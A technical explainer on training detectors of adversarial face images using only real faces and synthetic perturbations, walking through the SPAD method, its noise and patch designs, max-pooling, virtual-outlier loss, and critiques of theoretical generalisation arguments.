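# Detecting Adversarial Faces Without Attack Data: Training on Real Faces and Synthetic Perturbations

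## Adversarial faces and the problem of unseen attacks

An adversarial face is a face image deliberately altered to make a face recognition system match it wrongly. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Because phones, payment services and border gates use face recognition to check identity, researchers have built detectors that inspect each image for tampering before the recognition system uses it. Developers build most of these detectors by running known attacks and training a network to separate the altered faces from untouched ones. But attackers keep inventing new methods, and the training set contains no examples of them.

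In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) proposed avoiding this problem by training the detector only on real faces and copies of them with artificial noise added, without running any attack. It is an open question how well such a detector recognises attacks that were not in its training data.

### How a face matcher works

Face recognition includes identification, which searches for one face among many, and verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Both depend on a face matcher, a network that turns a face into a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few hundred) and compares vectors. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which software locates the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes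 sit in standard positions, and feeds it to the network. Training teaches the network to give photographs of the same person nearby vectors and photographs of different people vectors that are farther apart.

A common way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system decides that two photographs show the same person if their score is above a threshold. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020), which presents a defence, uses a threshold of 0.36 for ArcFace, a widely used matcher. A pair of photographs that scores 0.5 therefore counts as one person, and a pair that scores 0.2 counts as two.

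A false accept occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false reject occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. At 0.36, the false accept rate is 0.1%, or about one in a thousand pairs of different people. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are stricter and require a rate of at most one in 10,000 at a fixed threshold. NIST also runs a public test of matchers, and the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that the default false accept rate in its border-photograph category is one in a million. The algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 in that category still rejected only about 1.1% of genuine pairs.

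These figures cover only impostors who present their own unaltered face. NIST limits the use of biometrics partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks."

Evasion, also called obfuscation, causes a false reject, in which a person's altered photograph no longer matches their own enrolled one. Impersonation causes a false accept with a chosen victim. Evasion is generally easier because the altered photograph's vector can be anywhere far enough from the person's own, while impersonation requires a vector close to the victim's. Deb and colleagues, who deal only with evasion, tested ArcFace on about 485,000 genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 photographs. ArcFace accepted 99.82% of the pairs with no attack. FGSM, one of the oldest attacks, reduced this to 26.23%, and AdvFaces, a newer one, reduced it to 0.17%.

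### What an attack leaves in the image

In the simplest description, an attack takes a real face x and adds a perturbation η to produce the adversarial face xᵃ:

xᵃ = x + η, where ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε, the perturbation strength, limits each change separately. A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Wang and colleagues set ε to 5/255, or five steps on that scale, about 2% of it. A pixel of skin with the values (200, 150, 130) may become (205, 145, 133) but not (206, 150, 130). A change of five steps in one pixel is practically invisible, but an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 such values, and the attacker chooses the direction of change for each.

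Gradient-based attacks make that choice by calculus. Anyone who has a matcher's parameters can compute, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would make the matcher's answer better or worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, clips the total change to within ε. Both methods leave fine noise across the whole picture, including the background. Keeping the matcher secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can compute the noise against a substitute network, and that noise will often fool the matcher too.

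Generative attacks alter the face with a generative model, often a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. AdvFaces learns to change mainly the eyes, nose and mouth, which contain much of the information matchers use to distinguish people. Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN disguise the change as makeup. Wang and colleagues expect such attacks to leave small, soft-edged patches of slightly wrong colour around the eyes, nose and mouth, and little of the all-over noise that FGSM produces. Some attacks add no noise pattern. GFLM, one of the six attacks in the FaceGuard tests, instead warps the geometry of the face.

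Physical attacks put the alteration in front of the camera, for example as specially printed glasses. They change a limited area of the image by far more than 5/255, so the bound on ε does not describe them. They are also hard to detect by looking for traces of digital editing, because nobody has edited the file.

The list of attacks keeps growing. Kilany and Mahfouz's survey, published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, includes three examples. One method trains a varied set of stand-in networks so that its noise transfers better to unknown matchers. Another projects shifting light patterns onto a face. A third, Adv-CPG, builds the perturbation into a portrait while a generative model is creating it, so there is no clean original x to which η was added. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition*, a review of work up to 2025, concludes that face recognition on smartphones remains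 vulnerable to a broad range of attacks.

### What a detector does

A detector sits in front of the matcher and scores each incoming image for how likely it is to be adversarial. Images that score below a threshold go on to the matcher, and if an image scores above it, the system can refuse the image, ask for another or call in a person. The matcher doesn't change, so an organisation can add a detector even if it bought its matcher as a closed product that it can't modify.

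The two main alternatives are adversarial training and purification. Adversarial training makes the matcher more robust by including attacked images in its training data. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary faces. When Deb and colleagues trained the matcher FaceNet this way with FGSM, its accuracy on LFW fell from 99.13% to 98.27%, which nearly doubles the errors. Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the matcher. If it is applied to every image, it may also alter unattacked faces and cause the matcher to reject legitimate users. FaceGuard therefore runs a detector first and purifies only the images that the detector flags.

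Detectors also produce false positives, which are clean images wrongly flagged as adversarial. A service that checks 100,000 honest users a day with a false-positive rate of 1% will stop 1,000 of them. Raising the threshold for flagging an image reduces that number but lets more attacks through.

Because the result depends so much on the threshold, researchers usually report a measure that does not need one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three attacked faces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean faces score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of an attacked and a clean face, the attacked face scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking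 gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can overstate how well they work in practice. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three attacks but flags one clean face in three, while raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarms but misses one attack. The operator of a real system has to choose one threshold in advance. If a new attack produces lower scores than the attacks used to set that threshold, many of its images can fall below it even though they still score higher than most clean faces.

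### Why a new attack may get through

A detector trained on one attack learns whatever separates that attack's images from clean ones. These differences may be common to all attacks or specific to that one, and ordinary training does not favor the common ones. Deb and colleagues trained a classifier on real faces and FGSM faces and found that it failed on PGD, which is little more than FGSM repeated in small steps. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, detection carried over from FGSM to PGD but not to makeup. Both detectors missed an unseen attack, but which attacks a detector misses seems to depend on the set-up.

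Detectors can sometimes generalise to attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for general images, built on networks that link pictures with text. Trained only on PGD, it still performed well on four other attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025), also about general images, uses features computed from the image itself and reports substantial gains in generalisation across 16 combinations of differing training and test attacks. It nonetheless starts from the premise that detectors in practical use are likely to meet perturbations quite unlike those in their training data. Neither paper deals with faces or makeup. For face verification, Kilany and Mahfouz still list overfitting to specific attacks as an unsolved problem of add-on defences such as FaceGuard.

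### Four meanings of "without attack data"

One response is to train detectors without attack data. Papers that claim to do this mean different things by it, and there are at least four conditions to distinguish.

The weakest condition is that the developer stores no attack images, so nobody has to collect altered faces before training starts. FaceGuard meets this condition because its generator produces new perturbations during training, so its inventors say it needs no "pre-computed" adversarial examples.

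A stricter condition is that no attack runs during training. FaceGuard does not meet it, because its generator adjusts each perturbation to lower a matcher's similarity score between the altered face and the original, which is effectively an attack. Wang and colleagues instead add random noise and never check during training whether it fools a matcher.

Whether a detector needs access to the matcher is separate from whether it needs attack images. FaceGuard needs access to a matcher's internal workings during training, whereas Wang and colleagues' method needs no matcher. In their comparison of earlier methods, Wang and colleagues list three detectors that require access to the protected matcher but no attack images, and two detectors of forged faces that require attack images but no access to the matcher.

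The hardest condition to meet is that the design uses no knowledge of attacks. The self-perturbation method does not meet it, as its inventors openly explain. They studied how gradient-based and GAN-based attacks alter a face, then designed noise patterns by hand to resemble both. They also gave this noise the same strength, 5/255, as the attacks in their main tests. Their detector never trains on images from FGSM or Adv-Makeup, so both count as unseen attacks in the usual sense, but they designed it with both kinds of attack in mind. Success against an attack invented after the detector was finished would be much stronger evidence. Even a detector that models only real faces still depends partly on knowledge of attacks if its developers chose among versions by testing them on known attacks.

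### Attacked faces as out-of-distribution inputs

Much of this work treats an attacked face as an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. A conventional detector learns a boundary between clean faces and the attacks in its training set, and a new attack may fall on either side of it. An out-of-distribution detector instead tries to learn the region that clean faces occupy and flag whatever lies outside it, so in principle it does not matter which attack produced the image.

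This approach has two difficulties with faces. First, an adversarial face with a perturbation of 5/255 is almost identical to a real photograph, so any measure of what the picture shows places it well inside the region of clean faces. The detector has to measure something else that is regular in real photographs and that attacks disturb, such as how neighbouring pixels vary. Second, many harmless images are also unusual. A scan of an old passport photograph or a picture from a new phone model may differ from the training data more than an attacked face does, so a detector that flags everything unfamiliar will flag those images too.

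Wang and colleagues combine artificial noise, which gives the detector examples of what an altered face might look like, with an additional training term that tightens the boundary around real faces. They hope the tighter boundary will catch attacks that do not resemble the noise.

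## How a detector is trained from real faces and synthetic perturbations

The idea of training a detector on imitation attacks came from research on deepfakes, photographs or videos in which software has replaced or altered someone's face. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial faces. Later papers, such as *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), call their detector SPAD. Besides the artificial noise and extra training term, SPAD has a classifier that scores a photograph by its most suspicious region.

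### Self-blended images in deepfake detection

Early deepfake detectors did well on the kinds of forgery in their training data and much worse on others, so some researchers began making imitation forgeries from real photographs. One method blurred the face to imitate the lower quality of GAN-made faces, but it stopped working when deepfakes improved. Another, Face X-ray, trained a detector on images that blended one person's face into a photograph of someone else. It paired people whose facial landmarks (points marking the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw) were in similar positions. Some pairs still matched badly, and a network trained on obvious mismatches is less likely to learn subtle ones.

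Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, did away with the second person. A self-blended image combines two versions of the same photograph. The program makes two copies, a source and a target, and changes the colours and sharpness of one of them, picked at random. It also resizes and shifts the source slightly. Then it outlines the face using 81 landmarks, distorts the outline and softens its edge. This produces a mask M, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The blended image is

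I_SB = M ⊙ I_s + (1 − M) ⊙ I_t

where I_s is the source, I_t is the target and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where M is 1, the pixel comes from the source, and where M is 0, it comes from the target. On the soft edge, where M might be 0.5, a source value of 160 and a target value of 150 give 155. In half of the images, on average, the program also scales the whole mask down, which makes the pasted face partly transparent and the seam fainter. The result still looks like an ordinary photograph of the person, but its colour and sharpness change slightly at the outline of the face.

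Shiohara and Yamasaki used the target copy as the example of a real face instead of the untouched photograph. Because the target copy may also have shifted colours, the network cannot rely on a colour shift to identify a forgery and has to find the mismatch between the face and its surroundings. They also selected the final version of the network by its score on real videos and self-blended copies of them, so that step used no deepfakes either.

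With 720 real videos for training, this detector reached an AUROC of 93.18% on Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity deepfakes. The same network trained on blends of two people reached 69.40%. On another set, FFIW, the two scored about the same. The self-blended version reached only 69.11% on faces generated whole by a GAN, because those pictures contained no pasted face and so lacked the trace that the network had learned to detect.

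Many detectors trained on actual deepfakes learn the same trace. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) tested leading detectors that had not been trained on self-blended images. Two of them still separated such images from real ones with an average AUROC above 97%. This sensitivity can cause false positives. When Yermakov and colleagues brightened the face in real videos by 10% and pasted it back with a sharp edge, the detector GenD picked out the edited videos with an AUROC above 96%, even though the edit used no generative model.

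Yermakov and colleagues trained their detector on self-blended images and a varied set of 25,000 real faces. It had the best average of the detectors they compared across 15 sets of deepfakes. The 2022 method is therefore still competitive, at least for forgeries that involve blending. But they chose the detector's final version by testing on a set that included 4,474 deepfake videos, so they used forgeries to develop it, though not to train it.

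Deepfakes of this type share a production step, which Shiohara and Yamasaki could carry out on real photographs. Because adversarial attacks have no common step, Wang and colleagues imitated the traces they leave in the image, using two kinds of noise for gradient-based attacks and colour patches for generative ones.

### Point-wise and block-wise noise

To imitate a gradient-based attack, SPAD starts with an empty perturbation the size of the photograph. For each pixel, it draws a random number α between −5/255 and 5/255 and a random direction r, which has one component each for red, green and blue, and changes the pixel by α · r. For example, if a skin pixel has the values (200, 150, 130), α is 4/255 (four steps on the 0–255 scale) and r is (0.5, −1, 0.25), the change is (+2, −4, +1) steps and the new pixel is (202, 146, 131).

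In point-wise noise, every pixel gets its own change, which produces a fine grain. In block-wise noise, all the pixels in a small neighbourhood get the same change, which produces faintly tinted blocks. Wang and colleagues included both because neighbouring values in an attack's noise may be equal or different. The program picks a mode at random for each perturbation: point-wise, block-wise, or a mixture that adds the two. It then clips the perturbation to the permitted strength and adds it to the real face:

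ηᵖ ← Clip(ηᵖ, −ε, ε)

xᵖ = xʳ + ηᵖ

Here xʳ is the real face, xᵖ is the self-perturbed face and ε is 5/255. Clipping matters mainly in the mixed mode. If the point-wise change to a value is +4 and the block-wise change is +3, clipping reduces the sum from +7 to +5. In the other modes, the change is already within the limit as long as no component of r is larger than 1.

The paper does not specify the block size or how the program draws r. In the pseudocode, every pixel starts a block, so later blocks overwrite much of the earlier ones, whereas the text describes blocks around scattered points, which could leave unaltered gaps. The two versions would have different textures, and someone rebuilding SPAD from the paper alone would have to guess these details.

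This noise differs from a real attack in size and direction. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full five steps, while SPAD's changes range from zero to five. If α is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, its average size is 2.5 steps, so the training noise is typically weaker than FGSM noise with the same limit. The directions of SPAD's changes are random, so a face matcher would normally still recognise the person in a self-perturbed photograph. The label "adversarial" in the training set therefore means that an image resembles the output of an attack, whether or not it would fool a face matcher.

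### Colour patches around the eyes, nose and mouth

Wang and colleagues imitate the soft-edged traces they expect from generative attacks by adding patches of gradually fading colour where the face has the most fine detail. They call these "gradient colour patches", but the patches are unrelated to gradient-based attacks.

The program first finds the detail using the Sobel operator, a standard measure of how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. In its usual form, the operator compares the three pixels to the left of a point with the three to the right, counting the middle pair double, and does the same for the pixels above and below. On a cheek where brightness rises by one step per pixel from left to right, the horizontal comparison gives 8. At the edge of an eyelid, where brightness drops from 150 to 90, its magnitude is 240. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 50, which easily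 separates the two.

The program applies this test only inside an outline that it draws from the facial landmarks, covering the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth. It selects each pixel that passes with a probability between 0.016 and 0.040, and places a patch around each selected pixel. If 2,000 pixels pass, this gives 32 to 80 patches on average. Each side of a patch is 2 to 25 pixels long. The program uses one patch design for each selected pixel with a probability of 0.8 and other designs for the rest, so a typical face has many copies of the same patch. The patches will often overlap because there are so many in a small area.

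The paper gives contradictory rules for which pixels pass the test. In the pseudocode, a pixel qualifies if its Sobel value is below the threshold, and the version that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings uses the same inequality. In the main text and the appendix, the value has to be above the threshold. The main text and appendix are almost certainly right, since the stated purpose is to alter areas of fine detail, and the pseudocode would select the smooth cheek pixel and reject the one on the eyelid. Anyone rebuilding the detector should check the direction of the inequality in the released code, because the wrong one would put the patches around smooth skin and train the network to detect a different trace.

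The patches are also much stronger than the noise. The main text gives 5/255 as the strength of the self-perturbations and mentions no exception, but the appendix gives a range of 10 to 70 for the patches. On the scale of 0 to 255, that is two to fourteen times the limit for point-wise and block-wise noise, and a change of 70 is easy to see. The limit of 5/255 therefore applies only to the part of SPAD aimed at gradient-based attacks.

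Wang and colleagues added these patches to photographs from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution celebrity portraits, which they reduced from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side. Judging by the order of their description, they seem to have added the patches after the reduction, in which case the largest patch spans about a tenth of the picture's width. If they added the patches before the reduction, it would span a quarter of that.

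### The training set and the network

Wang and colleagues leave a random half of the real faces untouched and label them 1, for real. They perturb the other half and label them 0, for adversarial, so no photograph appears in both forms. Shiohara and Yamasaki instead put each real image and its self-blended version in the same training batch. Pairing makes it harder for a network to tell the classes apart by anything except the alteration, because the people, lighting and backgrounds are the same in both. SPAD relies on the random split to balance these features between the classes, which should work well enough in a large set.

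The software finds each face, aligns it and resizes it to 256 by 256 pixels. The network is a modified XceptionNet, a widely used image classifier. Wang and colleagues start with a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it can already detect edges, textures and shapes. The phrase "only real faces" therefore describes the data used in the last stage of training. That stage takes five passes through the data, and the experiments ran on two GeForce GTX 1080 gaming graphics cards. Training takes little compute partly because it doesn't require searching for an effective attack.

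The paper presents SPAD as one system for all attacks, but the released software uses several networks. The instructions in the code repository (Wang, Xian and colleagues, *SPAD*, 2023) give three test commands, each of which loads different trained weights: one for gradient-based attacks on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, one for gradient-based attacks on CelebA-HQ, and one for generative attacks on CelebA-HQ. The command for generative attacks also uses a different type of network, X_sep instead of X, and the instructions do not explain the difference.

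This matters because an operator does not know in advance which kind of attack will arrive. The obvious solution is to run both networks on every photograph and flag it if either detects an attack. If each network wrongly flags 1% of clean photographs, the combination will wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

The weight files have "best" in their names, but the paper does not describe a separate set of images for choosing the best version of the network. Shiohara and Yamasaki chose theirs using only real and self-blended images, and the same procedure would suit SPAD.

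### Scoring a photograph by its most suspicious region

XceptionNet converts the photograph into a grid of features, which Wang and colleagues set to 7 by 7. Each of the 49 positions holds a vector describing one region of the image. The regions overlap because the later layers of such a network combine information from a wide area around each position. Each region is therefore wider than the roughly 37 pixels it would span if the grid divided the photograph evenly.

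SPAD computes a score for every region and keeps the highest, an operation called max-pooling. A conventional classifier instead averages the 49 vectors and computes one score from the average. Averaging works well when the evidence is spread over much of the image, as it is when deciding whether a picture shows a dog. But a makeup attack may alter only a small area near one eye, and averaging dilutes that evidence with the regions that look normal.

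Suppose one region scores 6 for "adversarial" and the other 48 score −2. The average is

(6 − 48 × 2) / 49 ≈ −1.8

and the maximum is 6. If the usual logistic function turns these scores into probabilities, the average gives about 14% and the maximum more than 99%. A majority vote among the regions would also miss the attack, by 48 to 1. Wang and colleagues tried averaging and voting as alternatives, and max-pooling did best on both of their generative attacks. For noise that covers the whole image, the choice should matter less, because most regions contain some evidence.

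SPAD's final output has two scores, one for "real" and one for "adversarial", and the paper does not state how the maximum over regions applies to them. If the network takes the maximum separately for each score, the most suspicious region is compared with the region that looks most real. A maximum of 6 for "adversarial" against 5 for "real" gives a probability of only 73% that the image is adversarial, and against 7 the network would classify the image as real. This is weaker than the rule Wang and colleagues describe, under which one abnormal region is enough. Training could correct for this by keeping the "real" scores low, but whether one abnormal region was enough would then depend on what the network had learned.

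Taking a maximum also makes false positives more likely, since a clean photograph has 49 chances to produce one. If each region of a clean image had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the regions were independent, the chance for the whole image would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 4.8%

The true figure would be lower because overlapping regions are not independent, and an operator can raise the threshold to compensate. But a single strange detail, such as a reflection in glasses or a speck on a scanned photograph, can affect a maximum much more than an average.

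Max-pooling also affects training. Only the region with the highest score contributes to the result, so each image changes the network only through that region's score. Training lowers this score when the network wrongly flags a clean face and raises it when the network misses a perturbed one. Over many images, this pushes the network towards small, local signs of alteration, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted for makeup attacks.

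### Virtual outliers

For attacks that do not resemble the noise, Wang and colleagues added a regularisation term, an extra part of the training loss that restrains what the network learns. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, had designed it to make object-recognition networks uncertain about anything outside their training data. Their example is a driving system that has learned about cars and stop signs and confidently mistakes a moose for an object it knows. The usual remedy was to collect real examples of unfamiliar things, but *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes VOS as a chapter, describes this as costly and sometimes infeasible.

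VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, invents the unfamiliar examples. It does not draw pictures of them. It works with feature vectors, the lists of numbers that the network computes from an image shortly before it gives its answer. In SPAD, the method takes the feature vectors of the real faces and computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It then assumes that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, in which the density at a point v is

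p(v) = exp(−½ (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)) / ((2π)^(m/2) |Σ|^(1/2))

where m is the number of features. The expression after −½ is a squared distance from the mean, measured relative to how much real faces normally vary in that direction. The method draws random points from this distribution and keeps only those whose density is below a small threshold. These are the virtual outliers.

For a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 0.01 keeps only points more than about 2.7 from the mean, or roughly seven in a thousand draws. The outliers come from the edge of the real faces' distribution, so they lie just outside the area where most real faces are. Du and colleagues wanted them there because the network can easily reject an outlier far from the data and learns little from it about where the boundary should be.

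A single Gaussian may not describe real faces well. Du and colleagues fitted a separate distribution for each class of object, while SPAD fits one for all real faces. If the features form clusters, for instance because indoor and outdoor photographs differ, one broad distribution also covers the gap between them. SPAD would then treat the gap as typical and place few or no outliers there, even if no real face has such features. The outliers would therefore do little to help the detector catch an attacked face whose features fell in the gap.

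The original evidence for VOS also comes from differences that are easier to detect than an adversarial perturbation. In one test, Du and colleagues trained a detector on 20 kinds of everyday object and tested it on other kinds. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar objects, VOS wrongly accepted 47.53% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 56.89% for the best earlier method. An adversarial face is not a new kind of object, so VOS can detect it only if the small alteration changes the features.

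Du and colleagues report that their outliers worked better than GAN images or noise. SPAD uses both noisy images, as explicit examples of attacks, and virtual outliers, as a supplement. Some later work has returned to making outliers as images. *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) builds them from the training images and focuses on unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones only in small details, such as a hen shown to a network that knows landbirds and waterbirds. This is closer to the situation with adversarial faces, though a picture of a hen still shows a different kind of bird.

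### The uncertainty loss and its source

The extra term teaches the network to separate real faces from virtual outliers. A linear function f first converts a feature vector into a number, and φ, a small neural network, converts −f into an uncertainty score. The loss is

L_uncertainty = E_v[log(1 + e^(−φ(−f(v))))] + E_x[log(1 + e^(φ(−f(x))))]

where E_v is the average over virtual outliers and E_x the average over real faces. If an outlier has an uncertainty score of 3, it contributes log(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05. If its score is −3, it contributes about 3.05. For real faces the two figures change places. Training therefore gives outliers high scores and real faces low ones.

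Wang and colleagues print the second part in a more awkward form, with 1/e^(−φ) in place of e^φ, but the two are equal. Their formula also agrees with its source. Du and colleagues base the score on a quantity called energy, which combines the network's scores f₁ to f_K for its K classes:

E = −log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Real faces are the only class, so the logarithm and exponential in the energy cancel, leaving −f. Substituting −f into the VOS loss and simplifying gives the SPAD loss.

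Before the smooth loss, the VOS paper gives a simpler version that counts mistakes, but its inequality signs are reversed. Du and colleagues want real data to have negative energy and outliers to have positive energy, but the printed expression penalises those cases, so minimising it would train the network to do the opposite. The smooth loss has the correct signs, and SPAD uses only that one, so the error does not affect SPAD.

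The complete training objective adds a tenth of this term to the ordinary classification loss, which measures how well the network separates real faces from self-perturbed ones:

L = L_cls + 0.1 · L_uncertainty

VOS uses the uncertainty score to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. SPAD decides with the max-pooling classifier, which learns to separate real faces from artificial noise, and does not use the score directly. The virtual outliers can influence SPAD's decisions only through what the two parts of the network share, mainly the features. An attack with a high uncertainty score could still pass if the classifier flagged no region of the image. This indirect influence may be one reason the uncertainty term added no more than 1.5 percentage points of AUROC on any of the six attacks for which Wang and colleagues report results without it.

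## Theoretical arguments about generalisation to unseen attacks

The uncertainty term adds little, so SPAD's ability to recognise unseen attacks must come mainly from its artificial noise. Wang and colleagues justify the noise informally. They assume that gradient-based attacks leave similar traces because they all follow a network's gradients, and they write that "once we master all the similarities we master the attacks". Other researchers have argued more formally, some that random noise includes every possible attack and others that the noise distributions of different attacks lie close together. A theorem also suggests that catching every attack is about as hard as building a matcher that attacks cannot fool.

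### Random noise as a superset of attacks

The simplest argument comes from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*. Their detector estimates how uncertain a network is about an image, and they train it to be uncertain about real images with random noise:

x̃ = x + δ, δ ~ U(−ε, ε)ᵈ

Here d is the number of pixel values, and U means that each value gets its own random change, with every amount between −ε and ε equally likely. Deng and colleagues describe these images as "a superset of the adversarial examples" because the procedure could in principle produce any perturbation within the limit.

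If ε is 5/255, the permitted perturbations fill a d-dimensional box that is ten steps of 1/255 wide in each dimension. The noise that FGSM or PGD adds always lies inside this box, but training uses a finite number of random points from it, and almost none of them are near an attack.

FGSM changes each value by five steps, up or down, so its noise lies at a corner of the box. A 256 by 256 photograph has 196,608 values, which gives the box 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ corners. A random draw matches the attack's direction of change at about half of the values, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Fewer than one draw in 10¹⁸ matches it at 51% or more.

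Cosine similarity leads to the same conclusion. The cosine between random noise and any fixed attack direction is typically about 1/√196,608, or 0.002, so the two are almost exactly at right angles. In Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), FGSM moves the image 5 × √196,608, or about 2,217 steps, in the attack direction. Uniform noise with the same limit typically moves it 2.9 steps in that direction, 768 times less.

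This is also why random noise seldom fools a network. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) analyses linear classifiers with random weights, for which the random noise needed to change a decision exceeds the smallest sufficient perturbation by a factor that grows as √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) applies this kind of analysis to nonlinear classifiers.

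The superset argument therefore does not hold. Training on random noise lowers the detector's average error over the box, but to catch every attack in the box, the detector would have to be right at every point. A detector could be wrong on only one random draw in 10¹⁸ and still miss every FGSM image, because FGSM images make up an even smaller fraction of random draws.

### Shared local statistics

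A detector may be able to detect an attack without knowing its direction, by recognising a texture that attack noise and random noise share but real photographs lack.

Suppose neighbouring values on a patch of smooth skin usually differ by about one step, so the variance of the difference is 1. Uniform noise of up to five steps has a variance of 25/3 per value. If the noise is independent at each value, it adds twice that to the variance of the difference, which rises to about 17.7. FGSM noise of five steps has a variance of 25 per value, and if its changes to neighbouring values are unrelated, the variance of the difference rises to 51. A detector that learned from uniform noise to flag any variance of the difference above 9 would therefore also flag FGSM, even though the two noises are at right angles. It would be very reliable, since a face provides thousands of neighbouring pairs.

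This explanation covers only attacks that often move neighbouring values in different directions. TIM, another gradient-based attack, smooths the gradient, so neighbouring values usually move together. If TIM moved every value by five steps, and 95% of neighbours moved the same way, the variance of the difference would be only 6, which is too low for the detector in the example to catch.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. They trained a plain XceptionNet on CelebA-HQ faces with only one type of artificial noise at a time. With point-wise noise, which is close to the uniform noise in LiBRe, the AUROC was 99.6% on FGSM but 64.5% on TIM. With block-wise noise, it was 81.4% on FGSM and 98.9% on TIM. The superset argument can't explain this difference, because both attacks were limited to 5/255 and so their noise lies in the same box. The results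 fit the explanation that the detector learns texture, since fine noise should then prepare it for FGSM and blocky noise for TIM. The experiment covers only one network and one dataset, but the gaps are large.

Deng and colleagues seem to have run into the same limitation. In their ImageNet tests, they blurred the random noise with a probability of 3% to add "low-frequency patterns", meaning smoother ones. Blurring replaces each change with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the result stays inside the box. Blurring can therefore help only if it isn't enough for the box to contain the attacks.

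### The covering argument

Three of SPAD's inventors, Qian Wang, Hefei Ling and Ning Yu, later helped develop Perturbation Forgery. This method makes training examples by randomly varying the mean and spread of the noise from one known attack, such as FGSM. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* supports the method with a theorem about the distance between attacks.

The theorem assumes that the noise of every attack follows a Gaussian distribution, N(μ, σ²I_d), truncated at −ε and ε. The noise in each pixel value then varies independently around its own mean, with the same standard deviation σ. The supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* argues that clean images and attacked images both follow Gaussian distributions, so the noise, which is the difference between them, must too.

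That inference is invalid unless the two are jointly Gaussian. For example, let X be Gaussian with mean zero, and toss a coin to decide whether Y equals X or −X. Y has the same distribution as X, but Y − X is exactly zero half the time, so it isn't Gaussian. FGSM noise doesn't fit the assumption either, because nearly all of its values are +5 or −5. Assuming independent pixels also excludes smooth noise such as TIM's. The Gaussian assumption may matter little in practice, since the team got almost the same results on small images with a different distribution, but one of the theorem's two parts depends on it.

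The paper defines two noise distributions P and Q as proximal under ε if d(P, Q) < ε for some metric d and some ε > 0. Theorem 1 then gives two conditions for distributions Qᵢ and Qⱼ to be proximal, which the proof treats separately:

1. Both belong to P_a, the set of all adversarial noise distributions.
2. There are positive numbers ε_μ and ε_σ such that ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ < ε_μ and |σᵢ − σⱼ| < ε_σ.

As it stands, the definition rules out almost nothing, because any two distributions at a finite distance are proximal for a large enough ε. The argument therefore depends on how small the distance is.

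The proof measures it with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the first condition, it goes through a "zero-distribution" P₀, which always produces no noise at all:

W₁(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) ≤ W₁(Qᵢ, P₀) + W₁(Qⱼ, P₀) ≤ 2ε

No attack changes a value by more than ε, so each is within ε of no noise, and any two are within 2ε of each other. This holds if distance means the largest change to any value. For the second condition, the proof uses the formula for ordinary Gaussians:

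W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + d(σᵢ − σⱼ)² ≤ ε_μ² + d · ε_σ²

The distance is Euclidean, and the factor d makes the bound weak for images. For example, if two noises have the same mean and their standard deviations differ by one step, they are 443 steps apart.

The team deduces that all attacks lie inside a ball centred on the known attack's distribution, and that this set of attacks has an open covering, a collection of open sets that together contain it. The team then proposes that infinitely many random variations of the known noise would form such a covering, so a detector trained on them can recognise unseen attacks.

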